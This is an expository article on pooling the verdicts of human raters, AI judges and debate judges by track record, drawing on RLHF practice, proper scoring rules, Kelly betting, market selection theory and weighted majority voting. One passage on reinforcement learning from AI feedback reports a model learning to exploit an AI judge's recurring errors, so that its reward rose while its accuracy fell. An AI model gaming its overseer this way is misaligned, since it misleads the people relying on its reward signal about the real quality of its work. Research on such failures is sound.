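# Weighting raters, AI judges and debate verdicts by their track record

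## How ratings become a training signal and what a track record adds

Weighting by track record means pooling judgments so that people or systems whose past judgments proved accurate count for more. Markets do something like this without anyone planning it, because traders who are often right grow richer and their larger trades move prices more. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) also pool judgments on a very large scale when they train and check their systems on verdicts from many people and, increasingly, from other AI systems. They usually give every verdict the same weight, and whether they should is an open question.

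A *rater* is a person who compares or scores AI outputs, and an *AI judge* is a language model that does the same job. Either is an *overseer* when its verdicts are used to train or check an AI system. An overseer's *track record* is its past verdicts compared with answers that later became known.

### From one comparison to a trained system

A large language model first learns to predict the next word in a large body of text. This gives it broad knowledge but no particular tendency to be helpful or truthful, so developers train it further on judgments of its outputs. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) breaks it into four steps: raters rank outputs, and the developer pools the rankings, trains a "reward model" on them, and uses that model to tune the language model.

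*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how the chip company Nvidia collected and pooled ratings for more than 40,000 comparisons, each consisting of a prompt and two responses from different language models. Three to five raters independently score each comparison from −3 (the first response is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), with no zero. Suppose five raters answer +2, +2, +1, −1 and −3. The organisers keep the three scores that agree most, here +2, +2 and +1, and discard the two that favoured the first response. They then average the remaining scores and round to the nearest whole number, which gives a label of +2, "the second response is better".

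Dropping the outliers takes no account of any rater's track record. If the rater who answered −3 had noticed a serious error that the other four missed, the rule would discard that answer just as it would discard a random click.

The label then goes to the reward model, which is a model trained to predict ratings. It takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, r. Developers usually connect these numbers to raters' choices through the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a rater prefers response A to response B depends only on the difference between their scores:

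P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores give a chance of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which is equivalent to reducing the loss −log P for each choice. If the model first gives both responses the same score, the loss on the comparison above is 0.69. Raising the second response's score and lowering the first's until the second leads by two points reduces the loss to 0.13.

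Finally, the language model writes responses to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely, with a penalty for straying too far from the starting model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT this way with about 40 contractors. OpenAI trained the reward model on rankings for 33,000 prompts, then used it on 31,000 prompts that had no human labels. Raters preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. A small number of raters can therefore have a large effect on a system, and the reward model spreads their mistakes along with their good judgments. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimisation, skip the reward model and train the language model directly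 on the comparisons, but bad labels still harm the result.

### Where AI judges replace people

Human raters are slow and expensive, so developers now give much of the rating work to language models. According to *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels* (2026), AI judges are widely used to compare responses, score them against rubrics and grade translations. When an AI judge supplies the training reward, the method is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

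In the Google DeepMind paper *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on mathematics problems and had a weaker model judge whether each solution was correct. The judge voted eight times on every solution, and the reward was the share of favourable votes, so six out of eight earned 0.75. Averaging the votes reduces random variation but doesn't correct mistakes that the judge makes every time. The model in training learned to exploit such mistakes, so its reward kept rising while its share of correct answers fell.

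Using several different judges helps, though perhaps less than their number suggests. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of human preferences about advertising in AI responses, pooled eight AI judges by majority vote. The panel was worse at predicting the human labels than one fairly small judge trained on human preferences.

Sometimes the overseer sees an argument as well as an answer. In AI debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in *AI safety via debate* (2018), two AI systems defend their answers to a question and try to expose the flaws in each other's case. A judge gives the verdict. The judge was a human in the original proposal but is often a weaker language model in later experiments.

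### Equal weighting, and three uses of a record

Equal weighting means counting every overseer the same, as majority votes and plain averages do. It can also happen when each comparison has only one label. Because of cost, Ouyang and colleagues collected only one contractor's label for most comparisons, and all the labels then had equal weight in the loss function, whoever had supplied them. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey of the statistics involved, that the standard preference model assumes all raters share a single preference mechanism. The usual methods also discard the margin of the vote. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) observe in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* that a 3-to-2 vote has the same effect on training as a 5-to-0 vote.

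The default of weighting all overseers equally requires no track record, and it works well when they are about equally good and make their mistakes independently. Three raters who are each right 80% of the time will reach a correct majority verdict about 90% of the time. But if one is right 90% of the time and the other two only 60%, the majority is right 79% of the time, and the developer would do better to follow the best rater alone. Developers can use a track record to distinguish these situations, which they can't do from the votes on a single comparison.

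Developers already keep records on raters, mostly to exclude people. OpenAI chose its InstructGPT contractors with a screening test, and Coyne reports that agreement with the researchers below 75% counted against an applicant. In the data collection for *Play Favorites* (2025), a study of whether AI judges favour their own outputs, the organisers removed raters who repeatedly failed attention checks and had others redo their work. Exclusion is crude because the remaining raters' judgments all count equally.

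A track record can also set an overseer's pay. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, compare a fixed bonus for passing a quality threshold with pay that rises in proportion to measured quality. They prove that proportional pay needs fewer inspected labels to get close to the ideal contract. The purpose is to make raters more careful in future, which leaves open how to combine the verdicts they have already given.

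Weighting, the use of track records considered here, multiplies each overseer's verdict by a number that depends on the overseer's record, then adds the results to get the pooled verdict. Equal weighting gives every overseer the same number, and exclusion allows only zero and one. Choosing numbers in between is difficult.

### Scoring an overseer

The basic tool for building a track record is the *known-answer item*, a question whose answer the organiser has or will get and uses to score overseers. Studies of expert judgment call it a seed question or calibration question. The organiser may write items with obvious answers, pay experts to label some ordinary items, use problems with an answer key, or ask about events and wait for the outcomes.

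Attention checks are common and easy to run. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduced a large multilingual preference dataset, used attention tests for 9.4% of the tasks in its training phase, and a group of 500 raters had to pass at least 85% of them before starting the main work. Such tests catch raters who are not reading but are much less useful for ranking those who are. Average accuracy on the checks in the final *Play Favorites* data was above 97%, which leaves very little room to separate a good rater from an excellent one.

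Expert labels distinguish better between raters, but a rater's score then depends on how strictly agreement with the experts is defined. The same study collected three expert ratings for some items and counted a rater as accurate if their rating fell within the range from the lowest to the highest of the three. By that standard, raters were accurate 91% of the time on average, although their ratings had a correlation of only 0.33 with the experts' ratings.

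For an overseer who simply picks A or B, the natural score is the share of correct picks. An overseer who also states how sure he is gives the organiser more to work with. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked the judges of AI debates for a confidence between 0 and 100 along with each choice, and found that highly confident verdicts after a debate were more reliable. (A number on that scale is not yet a probability. A judge with zero confidence in a choice between two answers still has an even chance of being right.)

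To score stated probabilities one needs a *proper scoring rule*, a score whose expected value is best when the forecaster reports what he believes. Two are standard. The *log score* is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, and higher is better. The squared error, or Brier score, is the squared distance between the stated probability and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and lower is better. Take two forecasters, one who gives an event a probability of 0.9 and one who gives it 0.6:

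| Stated probability | Log score, event happens | Log score, event does not happen | Squared error, event happens | Squared error, event does not happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.11 | −2.30 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 0.6 | −0.51 | −0.92 | 0.16 | 0.36 |

The bolder forecaster scores slightly better if the event happens and much worse if it does not. Over many such events, the bolder forecaster does better under squared error only if more than 75% of them happen, and under the log score only if more than about 77% do. The two rules therefore rank the forecasters differently only when the share is between those figures. The rules differ much more for extreme forecasts. Squared error can never exceed 1, but a forecaster who gives probability zero to something that then happens gets a log score of minus infinity, which no number of later successes can offset.

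To see why these rules reward honesty, suppose a forecaster believes the probability is p and reports q. His expected squared error is (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The second term doesn't depend on q, and the first is smallest when q = p. His expected log score, p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q), is also highest when q = p. Some sensible-looking scores, such as the absolute error |outcome − q|, lack this property. Under that rule, a forecaster who believes 0.6 expects an error of 0.48 if he reports 0.6, but only 0.40 if he reports 1. An organiser who used it would train his overseers to exaggerate and then give the most weight to those who did.

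*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so about 90% of the events to which a forecaster gives 0.9 should happen. A forecaster can be calibrated without being informative. If half of all events happen, someone who always says 0.5 is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about which ones will happen. Their average squared error is 0.25, while a calibrated forecaster who always says 0.9 averages 0.09. But if only 70% of the events given 0.9 happen, the second forecaster also averages 0.25, and does worse than the first on the log score. Both rules thus penalise overconfidence and uninformative hedging in a single number, which makes them attractive as a basis for weights.

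### What any weighting rule needs

Any rule for turning scores into weights depends on having a right answer to score against. Mathematics has one, but in preference data the "right answer" is often a label from the developer's own staff, so an overseer's score measures how well he imitates them. That may be exactly what the developer wants, but it doesn't measure accuracy about anything else. Some disagreement also isn't error. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that raters genuinely diverged on about 39% of the pairs in one dataset.

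Weighting overseers by track record also depends on having enough scored items. If an overseer is right 80% of the time, his measured accuracy has a standard error of about nine percentage points after 20 items and two points after 400. With only 20 items, an organiser is unlikely to be able to distinguish him from a colleague who is right 75% of the time. Scoring more items requires known answers, which are usually scarce.

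Finally, weighting by track record works only if a rater's or judge's past accuracy predicts its future accuracy. Kenton and colleagues could check their AI judge against an answer key throughout training, and in the runs without debate its verdicts became less and less accurate. The judge was frozen, but the solutions it saw changed because the model writing them was learning what the judge would accept. A weight based on the judge's accuracy at the start would have been too high by the end.

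## How markets give accurate traders more influence

Markets also pool judgments, because traders who disagree about an event buy and sell contracts on it, and the price combines their beliefs into one number. In the 1950s and 1960s, several economists argued that markets shift wealth to traders with more accurate beliefs, which gives those traders more influence on prices, so that prices come to reflect what they believe. Economists now call this the *market selection hypothesis*. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, trace the argument to Armen Alchian and Milton Friedman, who made it about firms, and to Eugene Fama and Paul Cootner, who made it about investors.

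Whether the hypothesis is true depends on the market and how the traders bet. In the simplest case it follows from arithmetic, and a developer could use the same arithmetic to weight raters or AI judges.

### How much a trader stakes

Suppose a contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, and its price is 65 cents. A trader who gives the event a probability of 0.8 expects to make 15 cents on each contract. If he wanted only to maximise his expected wealth, he would spend all his money on every such offer, and sooner or later he would lose everything. Staking the same small sum each time would be safer, but his winnings wouldn't compound.

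Under the *Kelly rule*, which John Kelly published in 1956, a trader stakes the amount that maximises the expected logarithm of their wealth. Each gain or loss multiplies the trader's wealth by some factor, and the logarithms of these factors add up. In the long run, a trader who follows the rule therefore almost certainly ends up richer than an otherwise identical trader who doesn't.

Suppose the price is m, the trader's probability is p, and he spends a fraction f of his wealth on contracts. The bet multiplies his wealth by 1 − f + f/m if the event happens and by 1 − f if it doesn't. He therefore chooses f to maximise

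p log(1 − f + f/m) + (1 − p) log(1 − f)

and the maximum is at f = (p − m)/(1 − m). The trader above should stake 0.15/0.35, or 43% of his wealth. Someone who thinks the event less likely than the price implies will bet against it, and the same calculation gives a stake of (m − p)/m.

Putting these stakes back into the formula for wealth shows that, whichever side of the bet a trader takes, his wealth changes by a factor of p/m if the event happens and (1 − p)/(1 − m) if it doesn't. Each bet multiplies his wealth by the probability he gave to the actual outcome, divided by the price of that outcome.

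### Wealth as a running total of log scores

Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, worked out what happens when every trader follows the Kelly rule, takes the price as given and doesn't revise his beliefs in the light of it. Let w_i be trader i's share of all the wealth in the market, so that the shares add up to 1. Trading moves money around without creating any, so the shares must still add up to 1 after the event. If the event happens, their new total is the sum of w_i × p_i/m, and setting this equal to 1 gives

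m = w_1 p_1 + w_2 p_2 + … + w_n p_n

The price is the wealth-weighted average of the traders' beliefs.

Suppose traders A and B start with $50 each, and A gives every event in a series a probability of 0.8 while B gives each one 0.5. The first price is 0.65. A spends $21.43 on about 33 contracts, and B spends $11.54 on the same number of opposing contracts at 35 cents each. If the event happens, A has $61.54, B has $38.46, and the next price rises to 0.68. If it doesn't, A has $28.57 and the next price falls to 0.59. A loses more from a miss than it gains from a success because its forecast was more confident than B's.

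After ten events, the result depends only on how many happened and not on their order:

| Events that happened, out of 10 | A's share of the wealth | Next price |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 0.53 |
| 6 | 30% | 0.59 |
| 7 | 63% | 0.69 |
| 8 | 87% | 0.76 |

The 87% comes from comparing the probabilities the two traders gave to the whole series. A gave it 0.8⁸ × 0.2², or about 0.0067, and B gave it 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.00098. The ratio of these probabilities, 6.9 to 1, is also the ratio of the traders' wealth.

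This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given new evidence. A statistician unsure whether A or B had the right forecast might start by giving each a probability of one half. After seeing the outcome, he would multiply each probability by the chance that forecaster had given that outcome, then divide by the total so that the two add up to 1. The total is the market price, and the new probabilities are the traders' new shares of the wealth.

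If two traders start with equal wealth, the logarithm of the ratio between their wealth equals the difference between their total log scores. Their relative wealth therefore tracks their cumulative scores under the proper scoring rule from the previous section, even if neither knows what a scoring rule is. A trader who rules out something that then happens permanently loses all his money, which corresponds to the log score's unlimited penalty for the same mistake.

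Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated the process with 100 Kelly bettors who started with equal wealth and held fixed beliefs drawn at random between 0 and 1. After 15 trials, in which the event had happened 10 times, the richest traders were those with beliefs near two thirds. Over 150 trials, the price stayed very close to the observed frequency of the event. Since no trader's beliefs changed, the price improved only because wealth moved between traders.

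### How far the price can fall behind the best trader

A newcomer to this market doesn't know which trader will turn out to be the best. *Regret* measures the effect of not knowing this. It is how much worse a pooled forecast did over a series of questions than the best single forecaster in the pool. Here the pooled forecast is the price, and log loss (the log score with its sign reversed) measures how badly a forecast did.

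Beygelzimer and colleagues give a short proof that regret has a limit. Let L be the price's total log loss over all the questions and L_i the total for trader i. Each question multiplies trader i's wealth by his probability for the outcome divided by the price, so his final share is w_i × e^(L − L_i), where w_i is the share he started with. Nobody can own more than the whole market, so this is at most 1. Taking logarithms gives

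L − L_i ≤ ln(1/w_i)

With 100 traders who start equal, the price's total loss can exceed the best trader's by at most ln(100), about 4.6. This bound holds for any sequence of outcomes, even one an opponent chose to make the market look bad, and it doesn't grow with the number of questions. Averaged over 1,000 questions, it is less than 0.005 per question. Over ten questions it is 0.46 per question, which is a weak guarantee, since a forecaster who always predicts 0.5 loses only 0.69 per question.

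The two-trader example shows the same slow start. When eight of the ten events happened, A's total loss was 5.00 and the market's was 5.56, a gap within the limit of ln(2), or 0.69. A forecaster who ignored the traders' records and always used the plain average of 0.65 would have lost 5.55, slightly less than the market. But over 100 events of which 80 happened, the plain average would lose 55.5 and the market at most 50.7.

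Computer scientists call this update a *multiplicative-weights* or exponential-weights algorithm. The general version gives each forecaster a weight, multiplies it after every question by e^(−η × loss), and rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. The number η sets how strongly each result affects the weights. With log loss and η = 1, the multiplier is the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome, and the weights change as shares of wealth do in the Kelly market. If a judge only picks A or B, the loss can instead be 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. With η = 0.5, each mistake then cuts the judge's weight by 39% before rescaling.

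Having more traders makes it more likely that a good one is present, but it also loosens the regret bound and increases the role of luck. *Market selection in large economies* (Massari, 2019) describes a market with one trader for every possible sequence of coin tosses, each certain that his own sequence will occur. With ten tosses there are 1,024 traders, and after the last toss one of them has a perfect record. In a Kelly market he would own everything, although he knows nothing about the eleventh toss. The price would have been 0.5 throughout, giving a total loss of ln(1,024), or about 6.93, which is the most the regret bound allows. In Massari's full model, which has a continuum of traders with less extreme beliefs, lucky traders can take all the wealth from skilled ones, yet prices still become accurate. An organiser who wants only a good pooled forecast might accept that, but it would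 matter more to one who planned to use the winner's judgment elsewhere.

### AI agents in a betting pool

Qian (2026), in *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents*, tested these predictions on copies of the language model Claude Opus 4.8. In each round the agents bet on eight possible states of a small artificial world, and those who had money on the true state split the pool. Three agents received readings of the same yes-or-no fact. One agent's readings were always right, another's were wrong 10% of the time and the third's were wrong 25% of the time. After 40 rounds of Kelly betting, the best-informed agent should have roughly 440,000 times the wealth of the next. In all five runs, that agent finished with at least 99.9% of the wealth.

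In a second test, Qian gave two agents identical information and expected them to finish with equal wealth, but they did so in only two of the four runs that could be scored. The agents tended to stake all their money on the states they thought likely. When random variation in the model's output led one agent to bet on a losing state, it lost everything and could not bet again. A Kelly bettor with any doubt would have kept some money on the other states. Bettors who overstate their certainty can therefore lose their influence through one chance error, even if they know as much as the winner.

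### Markets where people save and spend

Real traders don't all follow the Kelly rule. They spend some of their wealth, save the rest, and differ in how much risk they will take. Three papers by Lawrence Blume, David Easley and Alvaro Sandroni examine whether accurate traders still win.

In the first, from 1992, Blume and Easley assumed that everyone saved at the same rate. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, summarises their result. Traders who maximise expected log wealth eventually own everything, but if no trader does this, the winners need not be the best forecasters, because someone can forecast well and still bet badly. For example, a trader who knows that an event has a probability of 0.8 and bets everything on it each time will soon be bankrupt, while a worse forecaster who bets moderately keeps trading.

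Sandroni then let traders choose how much to save. He found that among equally patient traders, those who make accurate predictions prosper and the others are driven out of the market, whatever their attitude to risk. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extended this result to every economy in which no trader could be made better off without making another worse off.

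Both results cover *complete markets*, in which traders can bet on every possible outcome at every date. They also involve a *discount factor*, which measures patience. A trader with a discount factor of 0.95 values a given benefit next period at 95% of the same benefit now. The remaining ingredient is a measure of how wrong a trader is. The *Kullback–Leibler distance* of a belief p from the true probabilities q is

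D = sum over outcomes s of q(s) × log(q(s)/p(s))

This distance is the average log score a forecaster loses per question by reporting p when the true probability is q, and it is zero only when p equals q. If the true probability in the earlier example is 0.8, A's distance is 0 and B's is 0.193. Over ten questions B's distance adds up to 1.93, and e^1.93 gives the 6.9-to-1 wealth ratio found above.

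In *The Market Organism*, a draft they wrote for a European Central Bank conference, Blume and Easley (2006) combine patience and accuracy in a *survival index*:

survival index = log(discount factor) − D

Any trader whose index is below the highest in the market eventually ends up with nothing. If one trader has the highest index, prices converge to his beliefs. (In Corollary 1 of the draft, Blume and Easley write "minimal" survival index where they mean "maximal", as their Theorem 2 makes clear.)

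Attitude to risk doesn't appear in the index, which seems odd when it mattered so much in the 1992 paper. The explanation lies in how a trader plans his spending. In a complete market he can buy consumption for any particular history of outcomes, and he buys until the last unit is worth its price to him. Its value is the product of three things: his discount factor raised to the power t (for t periods ahead), the probability P he gives to that history, and his marginal utility u′, meaning the benefit of a little more consumption. Every trader faces the same prices, so in a comparison of two traders the prices cancel:

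u′_2 / u′_1 = constant × (β_1/β_2)^t × P_1/P_2

Here β is the discount factor. If we take logarithms of both sides and divide by t, the right-hand side approaches trader 1's survival index minus trader 2's as the history gets longer. If trader 1 has the lower index, the ratio on the left therefore shrinks towards zero. Trader 2's marginal utility can't shrink to zero, because the total amount to consume is limited, so trader 1's must grow without limit. That happens only if his consumption approaches zero.

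The shape of each trader's utility affects how quickly this happens but not who loses. More cautious traders make smaller bets, so wealth moves more slowly. For a common family of utility functions with a risk-aversion number γ, the ratio of two traders' consumption is the ratio under log utility raised to the power 1/γ. If A and B both had γ = 2 and began with equal consumption, A's lead after those ten events would be 2.6 to 1 instead of 6.9 to 1.

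Blume and Easley give a less mathematical reason in their 2007 survey. A trader who is sure that an event happens half the time thinks it practically impossible that the event will happen 80% of the time over a long period. He gladly sells his claims that pay out in that case in exchange for more consumption in the cases he thinks likely. If the true frequency is 80%, he has sold the claims that pay out.

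In these models, one trader eventually ends up with almost all the wealth, even when the traders differ only slightly. If two equally patient log-utility traders differ in accuracy by only 0.01 per question, the better one can expect to be 2.7 times as rich as the other after 100 questions and about 22,000 times as rich after 1,000. A weighting rule that behaves this way suits an organiser who trusts the scores and has a great many of them.

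### Traders who learn

The traders so far have had fixed beliefs. A Bayesian learner starts with a set of possible models of the world, gives each a probability, and updates those probabilities as results come in. In their 2006 journal article, Blume and Easley show that, other things equal, markets favour Bayesian learners whose set includes the true model. Among those learners, markets favour the ones with fewer quantities to estimate.

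In his lecture slides *The Market Selection Hypothesis*, Beker (2016) gives the size of this second effect. Each additional quantity a learner has to estimate lowers the learner's log score by roughly half the logarithm of the number of observations. After 1,000 observations that is about 3.5 points, enough to make the simpler learner about 30 times as rich, apart from a constant that depends on the details. Both learners end up with nearly correct beliefs, but the one with more to estimate makes larger mistakes while learning and never recovers the money lost. The simpler learner wins only if the truth is simple enough to be among the possibilities he considers. Beker also notes that the selection result doesn't cover every kind of prior belief. He and Emilio Espino found cases in which a trader who never learns survives alongside one who does.

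Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos (2025), in *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents*, connect these results to regret. They measure each trader's regret against the best fixed allocation of wealth he could have chosen in hindsight. If two traders start with equal wealth, the logarithm of the ratio of their later wealth equals the difference between their regrets. A trader survives only if his regret stays within a constant of every rival's. Many learning algorithms have regret that grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds, which computer scientists usually consider excellent. But a trader using such an algorithm still loses everything in a market with a Bayesian learner whose short list of models includes the true one.

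The Bayesian loses his advantage if the truth isn't on the list, even if something on the list is very close to it. His regret then grows in proportion to the number of rounds, and he loses to any trader whose average regret goes to zero. Easley and colleagues show that small random errors in his updating have the same effect. An AI judge that revises its standards as answers come in is also a learner, and its early record might be weak evidence of whether it can keep up with the others.

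### Where selection goes wrong

A more patient trader can beat a more accurate one. Suppose an event has a probability of 0.5. One trader knows this and has a discount factor of 0.95, so his survival index is log(0.95) − 0, or −0.051. Another has a discount factor of 0.99 but believes the probability is 0.6, a distance of about 0.02 from the truth, so his index is log(0.99) − 0.02, or −0.030. The second trader saves more, so he eventually owns everything and the price settles at 0.6, even though the first trader knew the true probability from the start.

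The result also fails in *incomplete markets*, where traders can't bet on everything they disagree about. In one case Blume and Easley describe, overoptimistic traders push up the price of an asset, and traders with correct beliefs respond sensibly by consuming more now and saving less. The accurate traders' wealth then shrinks relative to the optimists', and they have no other bet that would let them profit from the optimists' mistake.

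Coury and Sciubba (2009) identify a more general problem in *Belief Heterogeneity and Survival in Incomplete Markets*. When a market has too few assets, many different beliefs lead to exactly the same trades. Suppose there are three possible outcomes but traders can bet only on whether the first one happens. A trader may be badly wrong about the relative chances of the second and third without losing money over it. They prove that traders with incorrect beliefs can survive in such markets. They also construct cases in which a trader with incorrect beliefs survives and affects prices despite being less patient than a rival with correct beliefs.

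If no trader is right, the price settles on the forecast of the least wrong trader. In the earlier example, A says 0.8 and B says 0.5. If the true probability is 0.65 and they have equal wealth, the market starts at exactly the right price. But B's distance from the truth is 0.046 and A's is 0.061, so B tends to gain wealth from A. After 300 events, B can expect to have about 99% of the wealth, and the price will be close to 0.5. The price becomes less accurate because, as *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* points out, selecting the most accurate trader loses any accuracy that came from balancing opposite biases.

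Shifting money toward accurate traders also cannot improve the answer to a question that every trader gets wrong. In the experiments for *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten language-model agents traded on 50 questions and kept their winnings from one question to the next, so accurate agents had more to bet with. The agents were all right or all wrong on the same question much more often than they would have been if their errors were independent.

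The price can also fail to settle on the truth when traders are equally accurate. Suppose a coin is fair, one trader always gives heads a probability of two thirds, and another always gives it one third. Each head doubles the first trader's wealth relative to the second's, and each tail halves it. After 100 tosses, a surplus of ten heads or ten tails is ordinary, and it makes one trader 1,024 times as rich as the other. The lead keeps changing hands, and the price swings between one third and two thirds without ever settling on one half. Blume and Easley show in their draft that with more than three possible outcomes, a trader whose beliefs lie in the middle of an equally accurate group can disappear from the market.

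Massari (2013), in *Comment on If You're so Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?*, disproved Theorem 8 of the 2006 journal article with a counterexample. The theorem was supposed to give a sufficient condition for a trader's share of the wealth to fall to zero. The condition compares traders by adding up how inaccurate each is expected to be in every period.

*Markets with heterogeneous beliefs* (Massari, 2017) explains the mistake by adding a third trader to the two biased coin forecasters. He copies whichever of them is ahead, or says 0.5 when they are level. In any single period he is at least as accurate as the other two, and when they are level he is exactly right. He still loses everything, although the condition in Theorem 8 implies that he should take over the market. When the lead changes, he is still copying the old leader. Each time the two return to level, his wealth relative to theirs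 is three quarters of what it was when they were last level, and because the coin is fair, they return to level infinitely often.

According to Massari, the condition can mislead only when the gap between two traders' total log scores grows more slowly than the number of periods. The results above for traders with fixed beliefs and different survival indices don't depend on it. Massari's corrected condition compares each trader with the whole market. If all traders are equally patient, a trader disappears exactly when his record becomes negligible beside that of a Bayesian mixture of everyone's beliefs. Anyone who follows whichever judge currently has the best record could, like the copier, take a loss at every change of leader. The Kelly rule avoids this by keeping some weight on the judges who are behind.

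### From traders to overseers

In a pool of overseers, an overseer's weight corresponds to a trader's wealth, and a stated probability corresponds to a bet. On an item with a known answer, the bet settles when the organiser compares the probability with that answer. Some of the conditions behind the market results are easier to meet in a pool of overseers than in a market, and others are harder.

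Patience doesn't affect an overseer's influence, because overseers don't spend their weight. If they all start with the same weight and only accuracy changes it, the discount factor drops out of the survival index, leaving the Kullback–Leibler distance. But if influence also depends on how much work an overseer does, the amount of work can play a role similar to patience. When every label counts equally in training, a mediocre rater who labels ten times as many comparisons as another rater has ten times the influence, much like a patient trader who wins by saving.

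Bets are harder to obtain because the Kelly formula needs a probability for each possible answer, and most raters only pick one response or give a score. An AI judge can state a probability, but that number has to represent the chance that the answer is correct, as it would in a bet. Some researchers ask for the stake separately. In *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (2026), each language model gives a forecast and a wager, and can learn from past payouts how much to wager. The rule for setting the stake affects how fast weight shifts between agents. In the *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* experiments, agents staked a share of their wealth equal to their confidence minus the price, up to a cap. At a confidence of 0.8 and a price of 0.65, that is 15%, compared with 43% under the Kelly rule, so accurate agents gained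 influence more slowly than Kelly bettors would at the same price.

Real pools of overseers are least likely to meet the settlement condition. Every contract in the model market pays out, but most comparisons used in training never receive a verified answer. If a pool has known answers in mathematics but none in, say, medical advice, it is an incomplete market, and a judge who is excellent at mathematics but careless about medical advice will gain weight on both.

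The market results also assume that the truth doesn't depend on what the traders think. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi-Non-Ergodicity & Wealth Inequality* (Bouchaud and Farmer, 2020) studies a market where it does: the probability of the event equals the unweighted average opinion in the population. New traders keep replacing old ones, and those who happened to make successful bold bets become very rich. The price weights opinions by wealth, so it misses the true probability. Preference data can have the same structure. If the developer wants to know which response most users would like, a plain average over a representative group is the answer by definition, and giving some members extra weight can only distort it.

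The good forecasting record of actual prediction markets is weaker evidence for weighting than it looks. Blume and Easley suggest in their draft that these markets may owe their accuracy at least as much to traders learning from prices as to the selection of good traders. Raters who work independently have no price to learn from, so any benefit has to come from the weights.

A designer can compute those weights without running a market. Every overseer starts with the same weight. After each known-answer item, the designer multiplies each overseer's weight by the probability that overseer gave to the correct answer, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. Suppose three judges assign probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 to the correct answer. Their weights are 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17 after one item, and 0.64, 0.29 and 0.07 after a second item with the same probabilities. The pooled forecast for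 a new question is the weighted average of the judges' probabilities.

The regret bound still holds for the scored items, because its proof uses only the fact that the weights add up to 1. The designer can also change the market rule. He can treat any stated probability below 0.01 as 0.01, so that one overconfident mistake doesn't permanently remove a judge's influence, or choose a smaller η, so that weights change more slowly when few answers are known. Without a market, overseers don't have to trade, risk money or understand odds, but there is still an incentive to distort reports once having more weight is valuable.

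## Weighting votes by the odds that each judge is right

Given enough known answers, the market rule gives nearly all the weight to the single best judge and makes almost no use of what the others know. A rule from voting theory still uses the other judges' votes and can be more accurate than any single judge on the panel. It needs an estimate of how often each judge is right, and it assumes that judges make mistakes independently, but AI judges' mistakes are far from independent.

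### From majority votes to log-odds

The Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 covers the simplest case, in which a group chooses between two answers by majority vote and each voter is right with the same probability p, independently of the others. If p is above one half, the majority's accuracy rises toward 100% as the group grows. With p = 0.7, a majority of five is right 84% of the time and a majority of 25 is right 98% of the time. If p is below one half, a large group is almost certain to be wrong.

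To see why, suppose a group of 2k + 1 voters gains two more. The verdict can change only if the first vote was decided by a single vote. If the right answer was one vote ahead, both newcomers must be wrong to overturn it. If it was one vote behind, both must be right to rescue it. Write q for 1 − p and C for the number of ways to pick k voters out of 2k + 1. The chance of a rescue minus the chance of an upset is then

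C × (pq)^(k+1) × (p − q)

which is positive whenever p is more than one half.

Real judges differ in accuracy. The economists Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush found the best rule for that case in 1982, and Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, give a short proof. Suppose answers A and B are equally likely beforehand, and judge i is right with probability p_i whichever is correct. A vote for A is then p_i/(1 − p_i) times as likely if A is correct as it is if B is correct, so it multiplies the odds on A by that number. A vote for B divides the odds by the same number. Because the judges are independent, the factors multiply and their logarithms add:

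w_i = log(p_i / (1 − p_i))

log-odds of A = (total w_i of judges who chose A) − (total w_i of judges who chose B)

The rule picks A if the result is positive and B if it is negative. For any pattern of votes, it picks the answer more likely to be correct, so no other rule can be right more often.

The number w_i is the *log-odds weight*. It is 0.41 for a judge with an accuracy of 0.6, 0.85 for 0.7, 2.20 for 0.9 and 4.60 for 0.99. When judges are equally accurate, their weights are equal and an ordinary majority vote is best, as *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025), a paper on pooling language models, also proves. An organiser can make the two answers equally likely beforehand by shuffling the order of the responses. If one answer is more likely for some other reason, the organiser also adds the logarithm of its prior odds to the sum.

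A judge who guesses at random gets a weight of zero. One who is right only 30% of the time gets −0.85, so its vote for A counts as evidence for B. This makes it as useful as a judge who is right 70% of the time. But reversing a judge's votes is risky when its record is short, because a judge who guesses at random will get eight or fewer out of 20 items right about a quarter of the time.

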